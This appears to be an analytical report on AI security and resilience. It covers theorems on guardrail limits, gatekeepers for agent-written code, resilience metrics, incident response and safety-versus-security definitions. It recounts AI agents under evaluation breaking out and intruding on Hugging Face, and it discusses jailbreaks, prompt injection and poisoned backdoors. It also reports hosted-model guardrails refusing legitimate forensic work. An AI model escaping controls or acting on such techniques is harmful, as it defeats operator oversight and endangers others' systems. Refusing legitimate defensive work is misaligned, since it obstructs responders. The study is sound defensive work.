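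In the most prominent theorem about text, Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argued that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. His paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (December 2025), adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which established that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic.

Vassilev assumes that everything an AI system does is computation, so programs can handle truths and proofs as strings of symbols. Vassilev also assumes that the organisation running the system blocks prompts that its policy forbids. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because prompts can be of any length and anyone can lengthen a forbidden one by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. The last assumption is that the guardrails work as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with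 a proof that the program can verify.

In this argument, a system is robust only if it withstands deliberate attacks by capable adversaries who want to push it outside the policy, so a single successful prompt means it is not robust. In NIST's framework, the word describes a system that maintains its performance under varied circumstances, which is a much weaker requirement.

The proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Choose a number n and consider this statement about a forbidden prompt x:

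"Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first verified statement, and outputs the prompt that statement is about.

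This search program must contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus some fixed instructions. If n is a million and the instructions take 10,000 bits, the program is about 10,020 bits long. It would output a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify the statement for any prompt.

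The formal result is that no checker can verify every truth about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will get past any policy.

### A gap in the argument

That conclusion does not follow from the proof. The checker cannot verify a truth about the length of programs, but a filter can block a prompt without verifying that truth. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb", and the filter searches for that word. There are infinitely many such prompts, and the checker cannot verify Chaitin's statement for any of those it is true of. Vassilev's theorem applies in full, yet the filter blocks every forbidden prompt. The search program in the proof also has to list the forbidden prompts, and a program that can list them can already do much of what is impossible according to the conclusion.

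Real policies forbid meanings, which are much harder to recognise than words. Vassilev gives examples of attackers exploiting this through role-play, metaphor and pictures made of typed characters. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. These examples make his conclusion plausible, but the argument is informal and does not depend on Gödel.

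Vassilev's version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, has a further problem. If short programs can output every forbidden prompt, the chosen statement is false. He counts the checker's failure to verify it as satisfying the theorem, even though any sound checker should fail to verify a false statement.

The proof was published in May 2026 in IEEE Security & Privacy, a peer-reviewed journal, and there seems to be no published criticism of it so far. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), an older survey, warns that some theorems of this kind rest on implicit assumptions that limit their application, but still concludes that limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security.

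Vassilev's conclusion may be right even if this proof does not establish it. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about wrappers, which are defences that process a prompt before the model receives it. It proves that no wrapper can remove every failure if it treats similar prompts similarly and keeps the model useful. The theorem does not cover a filter that blocks one prompt and passes a nearly identical one, because that filter violates the first condition.

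### Programs that no rulebook can clear

A theorem from November 2026 is more firmly connected to the decisions defenders must make. Many agents write and run small programs, so an attacker who controls what an agent reads may also influence the code it writes. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads each program and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper uses a finite rulebook, and every verdict needs finite evidence that a machine can check. For example, someone can prove that a program misbehaves by giving the number of steps it takes to do so, because anyone can run the program that far and check.

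It is hard to show that a program will never misbehave, and no set of rules can certify every safe program without also certifying some unsafe ones. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and, if it finishes, sends a hospital's patient records to a stranger. This program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a computation will finish. Rules that certified all the safe programs and no unsafe ones would provide such a procedure.

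Such programs can be short and look ordinary. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers in turn and misbehaves if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when he wrote. Tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong with the program.

The theorem still allows a gate that never passes an unsafe program, as long as the gate may refuse some safe ones. Pérez-Acle's example is eBPF, a system that lets small programs run inside the core of an operating system and rejects any that its verifier cannot prove safe. The hospital could admit only programs that contain no network commands. None of them could send patient records over the network, but the gate would also refuse a harmless program that downloads the latest table of drug interactions.

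How many safe systems a strict gate rejects depends on how crude its check is. Pérez-Acle tested a gate that rejected any machine containing the forbidden action, using simplified machines small enough to classify exactly. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. More careful checks reached a verdict of safe or unsafe on 98.2% of 483,641 very short programs, and every verdict was correct.

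If no program may run for more than an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one for an hour in a sealed environment to see what it does. But no faster check can be right about every program, because an attacker can write one that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight gatekeepers. The one that ran the program for the whole time limit was always right, and the seven faster ones were always wrong.

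These failures are rare among programs not designed to cause them. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps caught every one known to be unsafe. However, an attacker will deliberately write unsafe programs.

Real computers have finite memory, which removes the impossibility in principle but makes little difference in practice, because even 300 bits can be in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a verifier can check one fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in any reasonable time, and that no method works for all finite systems. A defender therefore cannot have a check that is never wrong, always reaches a verdict and finishes quickly. The strict gate gives up reaching a verdict on every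 program, which is usually the most sensible choice.

### NIST's case for continuous updating

In June 2026, NIST presented Vassilev's theorem as a reason to abandon "one and done" security, in which a developer tests its guardrails, fixes the faults and considers the job finished. If every finite set of guardrails has a gap, then a set that has passed its tests still has one, and patching that gap produces another finite set, which also has a gap.

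NIST therefore recommends that red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, search constantly for new hostile prompts. It also recommends that developers update their guardrails against each prompt found, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This is possible in principle because the proof does not show how to find a prompt that works.

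The advice to keep looking for weaknesses is sound, but the theorem adds little to the case for it. Adaptive attackers had already beaten most of the 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, which was reason enough. The existence of a successful prompt also doesn't determine how hard it is to find. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and a single successful one might never be found. Only experiments could have shown that today's models are vulnerable to many prompts and that attackers can learn from failed attempts, which is why attackers often succeed within a few hundred attempts.

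Economics provides a better argument for continuous updating. If each attempt costs c and has a probability p of success, finding a working prompt costs c/p on average. At $1 per attempt and a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, that is $100,000. An attacker who could steal only $5,000 from one clinic would not bother. But if 1,000 clinics use the same assistant, the same prompt could be worth $5 million. A developer that blocks the prompt after ten thefts limits the attacker's takings to $50,000, so the attacker loses money. Fast updates can therefore deter attackers even if the guardrails always have gaps.

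### Limits that do not depend on recognising bad input

All this applies only to defences that have to recognise a hostile prompt or program. Some don't have to, including CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads outside material.

Suppose the hospital's pharmacy software rejects any order from the agent for more than 10 units of insulin. An attacker cannot get an order for 50 units through, however cleverly he phrases an email, provided that the software has no bugs and the agent has no other way to order. The software checks the number when the order arrives, so nobody has to predict what the model will do. Vassilev counts such interlocks among the guardrails his theorem covers, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a prompt could defeat this one. Pérez-Acle treats monitors that block a forbidden action as it happens as outside his theorem.

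Developers can also prove properties of the code that enforces such limits. In *Secure Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) designed a gate to protect the environment in which an AI system develops. For each security question, the evidence can be positive, negative, unknown or contradictory, and the gate accepts only confirmed evidence. They proved six security properties for the design, though a proof covers only the properties that someone has specified. An exhaustive check of their software within set bounds showed that it satisfied all six. The check also exposed a confused-deputy weakness in tool calls, which they closed by requiring a record of where each request came from.

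The main objection to relying on limits is that they still allow much of the possible harm. The insulin cap does not stop an order for 9 units for a patient who needs 2, and it delays treatment for a patient who needs 15. Limits do not help with the case that most concerns Vassilev, a chatbot that has learned dangerous information, because the answer itself is harmful.

### What a requirement can honestly demand

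No supplier can honestly promise that a general-purpose assistant will resist all manipulation. A buyer or regulator can instead demand a guarantee against a stated class of attack, or a measured level of resistance.

A guarantee should specify the attacks it covers, the share of inputs it applies to, and any chance that it is wrong. The insurer could require that, on at least 40% of scans, no change smaller than 0.64 alters the model's answer, with at most a 0.1% chance of error in each certificate. The hospital could require that nothing the assistant reads can cause an insulin order above the cap.

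Where nobody can give a guarantee, as with the meaning of text, the supplier should report how often attacks succeeded, how skilled the attackers were, how many attempts they had, and what counted as success. The attacks need to be new to the system. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the accuracy of one guardrail model, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 85.3% on the full test set to 33.8% on prompts that did not come from public datasets. The supplier should date the result, and the contract should require a new test whenever the supplier changes the model or its tools, or a much stronger attacking model appears.

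## Resilience: limiting damage and recovering

A hospital that takes every precaution may still lose its dosing model to an attack, a faulty update or a burst pipe in the server room. Resilience then determines whether the service degrades in an orderly way and how soon it returns to normal.

Reliability and robustness concern whether a system keeps performing at its normal level. A hospital could confirm that its dosing model meets its specification and stays accurate when records have missing fields or unfamiliar abbreviations, and still not know how long recovery from a failure would take.

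Suppose one dosing service crashes every day and restarts within a second, while another runs perfectly for ten years and then takes 30 days to repair. The share of time that a service is working is

U / (U + D)

where U is the average time it runs between failures and D is the average time needed to restore it. The service that crashes daily works about 99.999% of the time, and the one that fails once a decade works about 99.2% of the time. The hospital will barely notice a one-second gap. After ten years without a failure, though, it may have few staff left who are used to working out doses by hand.

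### Whether security includes resilience

NIST calls security and resilience "related but distinct characteristics", and a few lines later writes that "security includes resilience". These statements are logically consistent, just as an engine can be part of a car and still be distinct from it.

The second statement is too broad. NIST's account of resilience covers unexpected adverse events and unexpected changes in a system's environment or use, and many of these involve no attacker. If security included all of resilience, the hospital's plan for a burst pipe would be a security measure. The protections in NIST's definition of security are against unauthorised access and use, so they would not help with a flood, even though a flood damages availability, which security is meant to protect.

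Both statements can be true if the second means that security includes resilience to attacks. Resilience would then also cover recovery from floods, faulty updates and sudden surges in demand, which fall outside security, while preventing theft of the model's weights would be a matter of security only. For example, a hospital that leaves all its recovery planning to the security team may end up with a good plan for intruders but none for a bad update from its own supplier.

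NIST also describes resilience in two ways in the same passage, as withstanding events and degrading gracefully, and as the ability to return to normal function. A system that shuts down gracefully but never restarts would satisfy only the first description, so a buyer should ask for both graceful degradation and recovery.

### Depth, time and area

Engineers often draw resilience as a curve of performance over time, which drops when something goes wrong and climbs back as the system recovers. Three numbers summarise the curve: the depth of the loss, the time until performance is back to normal, and the area between normal and actual performance. If P₀ is normal performance and P(t) is performance at time t, the area is

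∫ (P₀ − P(t)) dt

from the start of the disturbance to full recovery.

Suppose performance is the percentage of dose orders that a system handles correctly and on time. System A's performance falls from 100 to 60, stays there for four hours, and then recovers at a steady rate over the next six. It loses 40 × 4 = 160 point-hours while performance is at 60 and ½ × 40 × 6 = 120 during recovery, or 280 in total. System B's performance falls from 100 to 20 for one hour and then recovers immediately, so it loses 80 × 1 = 80 point-hours.

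| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the loss | 40 points | 80 points |
| Time to full recovery | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Area | 280 point-hours | 80 point-hours |
| Time below 50 | None | 1 hour |

If patients are in danger whenever performance is below 50, perhaps because urgent orders wait too long, System B is the more dangerous of the two, even though it scores better on both time and area. Losing 80 points for one hour gives the same area as losing 8 points for ten hours. Treating those losses as equal is reasonable when measuring lost revenue, but wrong when patients need insulin. A hospital should therefore also set a minimum performance level and record how long a system spends below it.

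A single curve also doesn't show which patients are affected when performance drops. In practice, "orderly" degradation largely means handling urgent work first. If half the orders are urgent and System A handles those first, a drop to 60 delays no urgent patients. If it takes orders at random, the drop affects about 40% of urgent patients.

### Measuring an AI agent on a power grid

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) applied these measures to an agent that manages congestion on a simulated power grid. They did this because the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but gives no method for measuring robustness. The agent reroutes power to keep lines from overloading, and it receives a reward at each five-minute step for keeping the grid running well.

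The researchers altered only the readings the agent received, not the grid itself, in three ways. Random faults removed or corrupted readings for half an hour on average. A gradient attack calculated, at every step, the small changes that would make the agent's best action look least attractive. A trained attacker learned by trial and error when to attack and which changes to make. The gradient attack could change each reading by at most 10%, which earlier research had found was too small for the grid's own checks to detect. The trained attacker had the same limit for subtle changes, but it could also replace readings with zero or a very large number.

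For each disturbance, Tjhay and colleagues found the moment t_min when the reward was lowest and the later moment t_max when it was highest. If the disturbance began at t₀, then

time falling = t_min − t₀

time recovering = t_max − t_min

In one example, the agent's reward fell for about 190 steps (16 hours), then recovered over about 110 steps (9 hours). The table gives averages over 35 simulated runs of up to 28 days each.

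| Disturbance | Time falling | Time recovering | Largest gap in reward | Area per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, at five frequencies | 36–40 hours | 33–44 hours | 9.5–10.9 | 47–146 |
| Gradient attack | 40 hours | 39 hours | 8.1 | 10 |
| Trained attacker | 35 hours | 43 hours | 8.8 | 109 |

The times hardly differ between disturbances, while the areas differ up to fifteenfold. This is probably because the reward fluctuates a lot regardless of the disturbance, so its lowest and highest points can fall almost anywhere in a run. The highest later point also doesn't mark a return to normal, since a system may peak below its old level or pass it long before the peak. Tjhay and colleagues write that the gradient attack led to longer declines and recoveries than random faults did, but their averages do not support this, since random faults at the lowest frequency produced longer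 times on both measures.

The small area for the gradient attack is mostly evidence of robustness. That attack changed the agent's decision in fewer than 2 steps out of 1,000, compared with 53 for the trained attacker, so the agent had little to recover from.

The figures for the trained attacker need even more care. The time the grid ran before it failed or the run ended was usually more than 90% of its undisturbed time under random faults and the gradient attack, but less than 30% under the trained attacker. Yet the trained attacker's area is smaller than the area for some of the random faults. The area seems to cover only the time before the grid failed, which would leave out the blackout, the worst outcome. Reports of average recovery time should also include how often the system never recovered.

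Measured recovery time also depends on what is tracked. When the disturbed grid's state was compared with that of an undisturbed grid, recovery took 88 hours on average after the trained attacker's attacks and 24 to 28 hours after random faults. Measured by reward, recovery from the trained attacker took 43 hours, which was within the range for random faults. The size of a deviation was also a poor predictor of recovery time. In one run, the grid returned to its undisturbed state within about 100 minutes of a large deviation but took nearly 17 hours after a smaller one.

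All of this comes from one agent on a simplified network with 14 connection points. Tjhay and colleagues do not specify what scores a system would need for certification, and suggest working that out with grid decision-makers.

### Keeping a reduced service running

Redundancy means having a spare. If two copies of the dosing service are each down 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both are down only 0.01% of the time. A spare protects well against a broken server, but not against a fault in the model, because both copies run the same model.

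A fallback that works differently from the model protects against more kinds of failure. The hospital could keep a simple program that looks up doses in a fixed table by weight and kidney function, and gives no dose in unusual cases. It would be less useful than the model, but a pharmacist can check every line of the table.

The hospital can also have staff process orders by hand during an outage, provided it has enough of them. Suppose 100 orders arrive each hour, and the pharmacy can process 130 an hour with the model but only 40 by hand. After a four-hour outage, 240 orders are waiting. Once the model is back, the pharmacy clears this backlog at 30 orders an hour, so it returns to normal eight hours later, twelve hours after the outage began.

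Shutdown limits the damage from a system that has started to do harm. Shutdown is easy for a model that only suggests doses, since a doctor can prescribe without it. If the model controls a drug pump, switching it off in the middle of an infusion could be as dangerous as leaving it on. The designer then has to define a safe state for the pump, such as continuing at the last rate a nurse approved while sounding an alarm.

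Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the software, the data or the model. It requires a copy that the intruder could not reach and a way to confirm that the copy is clean.

Spare credentials are easier to forget. After an intrusion, the hospital has to revoke every password and key the intruder may have seen, and any program that relied on one stops working until it gets a replacement. Replacing them takes minutes if staff have prepared new ones and stored them offline. But if staff first have to find out which programs used which keys, revoking the credentials can cause a longer outage than the intrusion did.

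Robert Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that helps cloud customers with incidents, argues that organisations should do this work in advance. In slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop, Saul (2026) recommends documenting how a system degrades and where a compromise could hide behind normal-looking behaviour. He also recommends drawing up a decision tree that covers what staff can isolate without stopping production, and the consequences of doing nothing.

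### Why a model is hard to repair

According to the abstract of Saul's talk (NIST, 2026), every phase of incident response needs rethinking when the target is a model, a training pipeline or an agent. The difference from ordinary software is greatest in repair.

When ordinary software miscalculates a dose, a programmer can usually find the faulty line, correct it and release the fix the same day. A model has no single line to correct, because what it learned from false dosing records is spread across billions of weights, along with what it learned from the true ones. Deleting the false records from the training data does not change the weights. Further training on clean data may help, but Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived it, and a hospital that does not know the trigger cannot check whether the repair worked.

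The thorough remedy is to retrain the model without the bad data. A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations this takes is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The largest model in the 250-document experiment had 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens, which gives about 2 × 10²² operations. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, retraining that model takes about 14,000 chip-hours and costs about $35,000. A model with a trillion weights and 20 tokens per weight would take about 83 million chip-hours and cost about $208 million. Even with 100,000 chips, that is five weeks' work. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which lowers the bill, but staff, failed runs and later stages of training add to it.

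The hospital is in a better position if the poison is only in its own records and it has kept the original open-weight model. By the same formula, fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight model again on 10 million tokens takes the equivalent of half an hour on one such chip. Finding the false records and then testing the new model take more work. By the rule of three, the hospital needs about 3,000 test cases without a dangerous dose to show with 95% confidence that the rate of such doses is below 1 in 1,000. The old model's test results cannot count toward these 3,000, because retraining produces different weights.

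Restoring an earlier version takes much less work, because copying the weights back takes hours at most and the version has already passed its tests. But a version from eight months ago has not learned about a drug introduced since, and it may bring back faults that later versions fixed. The restored version also has to predate the poisoning. If the hospital updates its model every month and keeps the last six versions, and an attacker began adding false records eight months ago, every saved version may be affected. A hospital that uses a provider's hosted model has even less control, because it can go back only if the provider still offers the old version.

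Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the security company Sysdig found ransomware aimed specifically at trained models on companies' networks. Such models make good targets because they are expensive to train and their owners may have no back-up to restore. Storing a spare copy costs almost nothing compared with retraining, although each copy must also be protected from theft.

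### The Hugging Face intrusion from the defender's side

In July 2026, Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, had to recover from an intrusion by AI agents that spread through several of its internal computer clusters over a weekend. The agents were OpenAI models under evaluation, though Hugging Face did not know this when it published its account on 16 July. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials.

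Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with AI. It uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security alerts, and several signals that matched one another revealed the compromise. The company does not state how long detection took. One of its later improvements was to ensure that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

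Hugging Face then had to find out what the intruders had done. Their log contained more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about seven working weeks. Hugging Face had AI agents go through the whole log, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. It reports that this took hours instead of the usual days. Speed matters because until a company knows which credentials an intruder holds, it has to revoke all of them or risk leaving a stolen one in use.

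Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading models through their providers' commercial services, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the guardrails could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the attack data and the credentials in it within the company.

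Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before an incident occurs. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders in the middle of an incident cannot have their tools refuse to examine malicious files. Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the refusals he describes were a real obstacle. The company says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. A hospital with no AI engineers would find the advice hard to follow, and might do better to hire a response company that already has such a model. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, has a readiness checklist that covers whether an organisation could switch to a model it controls without first going through a purchasing process.

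To contain the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the route the intruders had used, removed them from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. Rebuilding a machine is safer than cleaning it, because an intruder may have left a hidden way back in. The company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to the police.

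It verified that its published software packages were clean, but for the public models and datasets it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. SANS's checklist also distinguishes between proving that files are intact and finding no sign that anyone changed them. An organisation can prove that its files are intact if it recorded a hash of every file before the intrusion and kept the hashes where an intruder could not alter them.

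Hugging Face did not publish how much of its service it lost or for how long, so nobody outside the company can calculate the depth or area of this loss. Even with those figures, the usual curve would miss part of the harm, because restoring servers to full performance does not make a copied dataset secret again.

### Response and recovery in the October 2026 guidance

Three months later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It covers incidents in which agents take significant actions nobody instructed, and classes these separately from ordinary cyberattacks. The guidance is mainly for organisations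 that train or test highly capable agents, but the NSA (2026) encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices.

The response stage involves collecting, retaining and analysing evidence, and mitigating and shutting down the undesired activity. These two practices can conflict, because switching off a machine may erase its memory, while leaving it on to study the agent gives the agent more time to act. Evidence is also more likely to disappear with single-use infrastructure (computers discarded after one task), which the agencies recommend where possible. Sending logs to a separate system as events happen lets an operator stop the agent at once and still find out what it did.

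There is a good case for stopping agents automatically. If the 17,000 events at Hugging Face had been spread evenly over 48 hours, the intruders would have taken about 350 more actions while a person took an hour to answer an alert. The guidance recommends mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent, and a written policy that software enforces automatically in defined situations. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA returned to the subject in December.

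False alarms are the price of speed. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, L the damage that an immediate shutdown would prevent, and c the cost of shutting down for nothing. An automatic shutdown is worthwhile on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × c

If only 1 alarm in 1,000 is real, L has to be at least 999 times c. That is hard to meet when the response is to shut down a hospital's whole dosing service. The hospital can lower c by letting the software cut off one agent's network access and leaving the decision about a full shutdown to a person. A false alarm then wastes a few minutes' work.

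The only practice in the recovery stage is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume activity. Ordinary incident response places more emphasis on restoration. In the general guide that NIST updated in 2025, recovery means restoring the assets and operations that an incident affected, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *NIST Releases Updated Incident Response Guidance Under Its Cybersecurity Framework* (2025). Restoring operations makes sense when an outsider caused the damage and is now locked out. But if the agent caused it, restarting the same agent in the same environment may repeat the incident, so the operator has to fix the gap in containment first. The preparation stage helps because it includes keeping clean copies to recover from.

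Someone also has to decide when it is safe to restart. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies want "shut down policies" for taking a model or a test offline. They also want company executives, once briefed on the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This seems sensible, since the engineers who run a test are often under pressure to finish it. But executives have commercial deadlines too, and the guidance is voluntary, so no regulator checks their decisions under it.

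More guidance is likely. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants, lists updating the general incident guide and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. Until then, organisations can learn from the drills that the October guidance recommends. The hospital could switch off its dosing model on a quiet morning and record how far the pharmacy falls behind, how long it takes to catch up, and whether its service ever drops below the level needed to keep patients safe. SANS suggests a harder exercise, in which two or more serious incidents happen in the same week.

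## How safety, security and resilience combine

A hospital can test its dosing system for accidents, attacks and outages. To judge from the combined results whether it can trust the system, it needs to know how safety, security and resilience relate. Specialists do not fully agree even on the boundary between safety and security.

### Intended and unintended harm

Most specialists distinguish AI safety from AI security by whether the harm is intentional. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, adopts both definitions.

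Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. To detect garbling, the sender adds a checksum, a number calculated from the text, and the receiver repeats the calculation. This catches accidents but not a forger, who can change the text and calculate a new checksum to match. To catch the forger, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. The best argument for sorting by intent is that the same damage, an altered message, requires different protection depending on whether it was deliberate.

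In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), Qi, Huang and colleagues put more weight on the direction of the harm. Safety typically concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that malicious outsiders do to the system. Critics point out that a chatbot jailbroken into explaining how to build a bomb often gives naive, impractical instructions, so little danger follows. On Qi and colleagues' view, the jailbreak is a security failure even if nobody could use the answer, because the guardrail it breaks is part of the system.

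*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), an older paper from computer engineering, defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and separately classifies whether the cause of a failure was malicious. A fatal overdose is therefore a safety failure whether a programmer's mistake or an intruder caused it. NIST's definition of a safe system is similar, since it mentions danger to life and health but not anyone's intentions.

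Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, regards the dispute as partly a matter of choice. People can define the words however they like, so the useful question is which definitions lead to better protection. She prefers an inclusive definition and methods based on systems theory. An analyst using such a method starts with the loss to prevent, such as a poisoned patient, and lists the actions that could lead to it: giving a wrong dose, failing to give a needed one, giving it at the wrong time, or continuing it too long. The analyst asks last whether an accident or an attacker could cause these actions. Much of the work therefore serves both safety and security, because a model given the wrong body weight for a patient will recommend the wrong dose whether the scales broke or somebody lied. The approach fits less well for a loss such as stolen model weights,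 where the system may keep behaving correctly.

Chinese and Russian each commonly use one word for both safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), so negotiators can agree on "AI safety" and mean different things. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes separate Chinese terms for engineers to use.

### Hard cases for the intent test

Suppose a caller pretends to work for the dosing system's supplier and persuades a pharmacist to change a setting. The system now reads weights recorded in pounds as kilograms, which more than doubles every dose based on weight. Because the pharmacist means well but the caller does not, a test based on intent has to specify whose intent counts. Lin and colleagues' definition suggests this is a security problem, because there is an adversary. If the pharmacist had made the same change after misreading a manual, it would be a safety problem, though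 the system's log might look identical. Showing the pharmacist the effect on a sample patient before the system accepts the change would help in both cases.

Some hostile inputs have no clear intent behind them. Qi and colleagues note that casual users feed them to AI systems out of curiosity or for fun, and give the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example.

An attack that exploits an honest mistake is harder to classify. Suppose the system has always assumed kilograms when a record omits the unit, and an intruder deletes the units from a hundred records. In Avižienis and colleagues' scheme, the deletion is a malicious fault and the programmer's assumption is a non-malicious one. The attack needed both, so its cause can't be classified as only a safety fault or only a security fault. This matters if the hospital sends reports of flaws to different teams. Its safety engineers might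 give the flaw a low priority because records rarely lack units, and its security engineers might never hear about it.

The intent test is hardest to apply to an AI agent that breaks through controls when nobody told it to. In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA call this a control incident, in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies treat prompt injections and deliberate backdoors as instructions, so an agent that obeys a hostile email has not caused a control incident.

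A control incident is a safety matter by Lin and colleagues' test because no human intends the harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* reaches the same result by defining security as protection against malicious actors "other than the model itself". But the agent may steal passwords and break into servers, and the measures that stop it, such as least privilege and separate networks, are security controls.

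The agencies call an event a control incident when an AI system is the source, and a cybersecurity incident when an information system or its data is the target. One event can be both. If nobody directed OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, the July intrusion was a control incident for the company testing them and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a robot arm outside its task may cause a control incident without compromising any information system. An ordinary ransomware attack is only a cybersecurity incident, because no AI agent is involved.

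Control incidents and harm can occur independently. An agent that recommends a fatal dose while following every rule, for example, can hurt someone without causing a control incident. The count of incidents also depends on the rules. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that "rogueness" measures the distance between a model's behaviour and a line that people drew, and is not a property of the model. An operator that set very few rules could therefore report very few incidents. The agencies' definition covers implicit policies as well as written ones, which makes this harder to do, but people can still argue afterwards about what the policy was.

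Knowing whether a harm would be accidental or deliberate helps in choosing a system's tests and tools, but it is little help in deciding which harms the operator has to prevent, because a patient, for example, would suffer the same injury in both cases.

### The argument for one requirement

The case for treating safety, security and resilience as a single requirement rests on three premises:

1. Whoever runs an AI system owes people protection from harm, whatever the cause.
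2. An attacker can make an insecure system cause harm.
3. No defence is perfect, so the system must also limit damage and recover.

If all three are true, an operator who neglects any of the properties has failed in the same duty.

The first premise holds even if attackers are responsible for attacks, because blame and protection are separate matters. A hospital locks up its morphine even though a thief would be to blame for stealing it. The law sometimes leans toward holding attackers responsible. Qi and colleagues explain that a US company that built no guardrails could be liable when its model causes harm, whereas if it followed best practice and users broke through, a court might find that the company did not cause the harm. The operator's duty does need a limit, since no hospital can stop every attacker, however much it spends. The operator should have to reduce the risk to an acceptable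 level and keep out a stated kind of attacker.

The second premise is true of many systems, but an argument that starts from physical harm justifies only part of security. Some breaches endanger nobody, such as the theft of a recipe chatbot's instructions. More importantly, security protects things other than safety. An intruder who copies psychiatric notes wrongs the patients even if the theft never endangers their lives, health or property, and the duty to prevent that theft rests on privacy.

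Safety specialists seem to see the relationship as similarly one-sided. In *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), a survey with 95 responses on this topic, they agreed that safety depends on security but reached no clear consensus on whether security depends on safety. Tallam (2025), in *Security-First AI*, goes further and argues that security must come first, as the foundation. Tallam is right that a safety measure does little good if an attacker can switch it off, but a security mechanism "contributes to safety without establishing it" (*The Conscience Fallacy*). For example, a well-defended dosing system can still poison patients if its specification omits kidney function.

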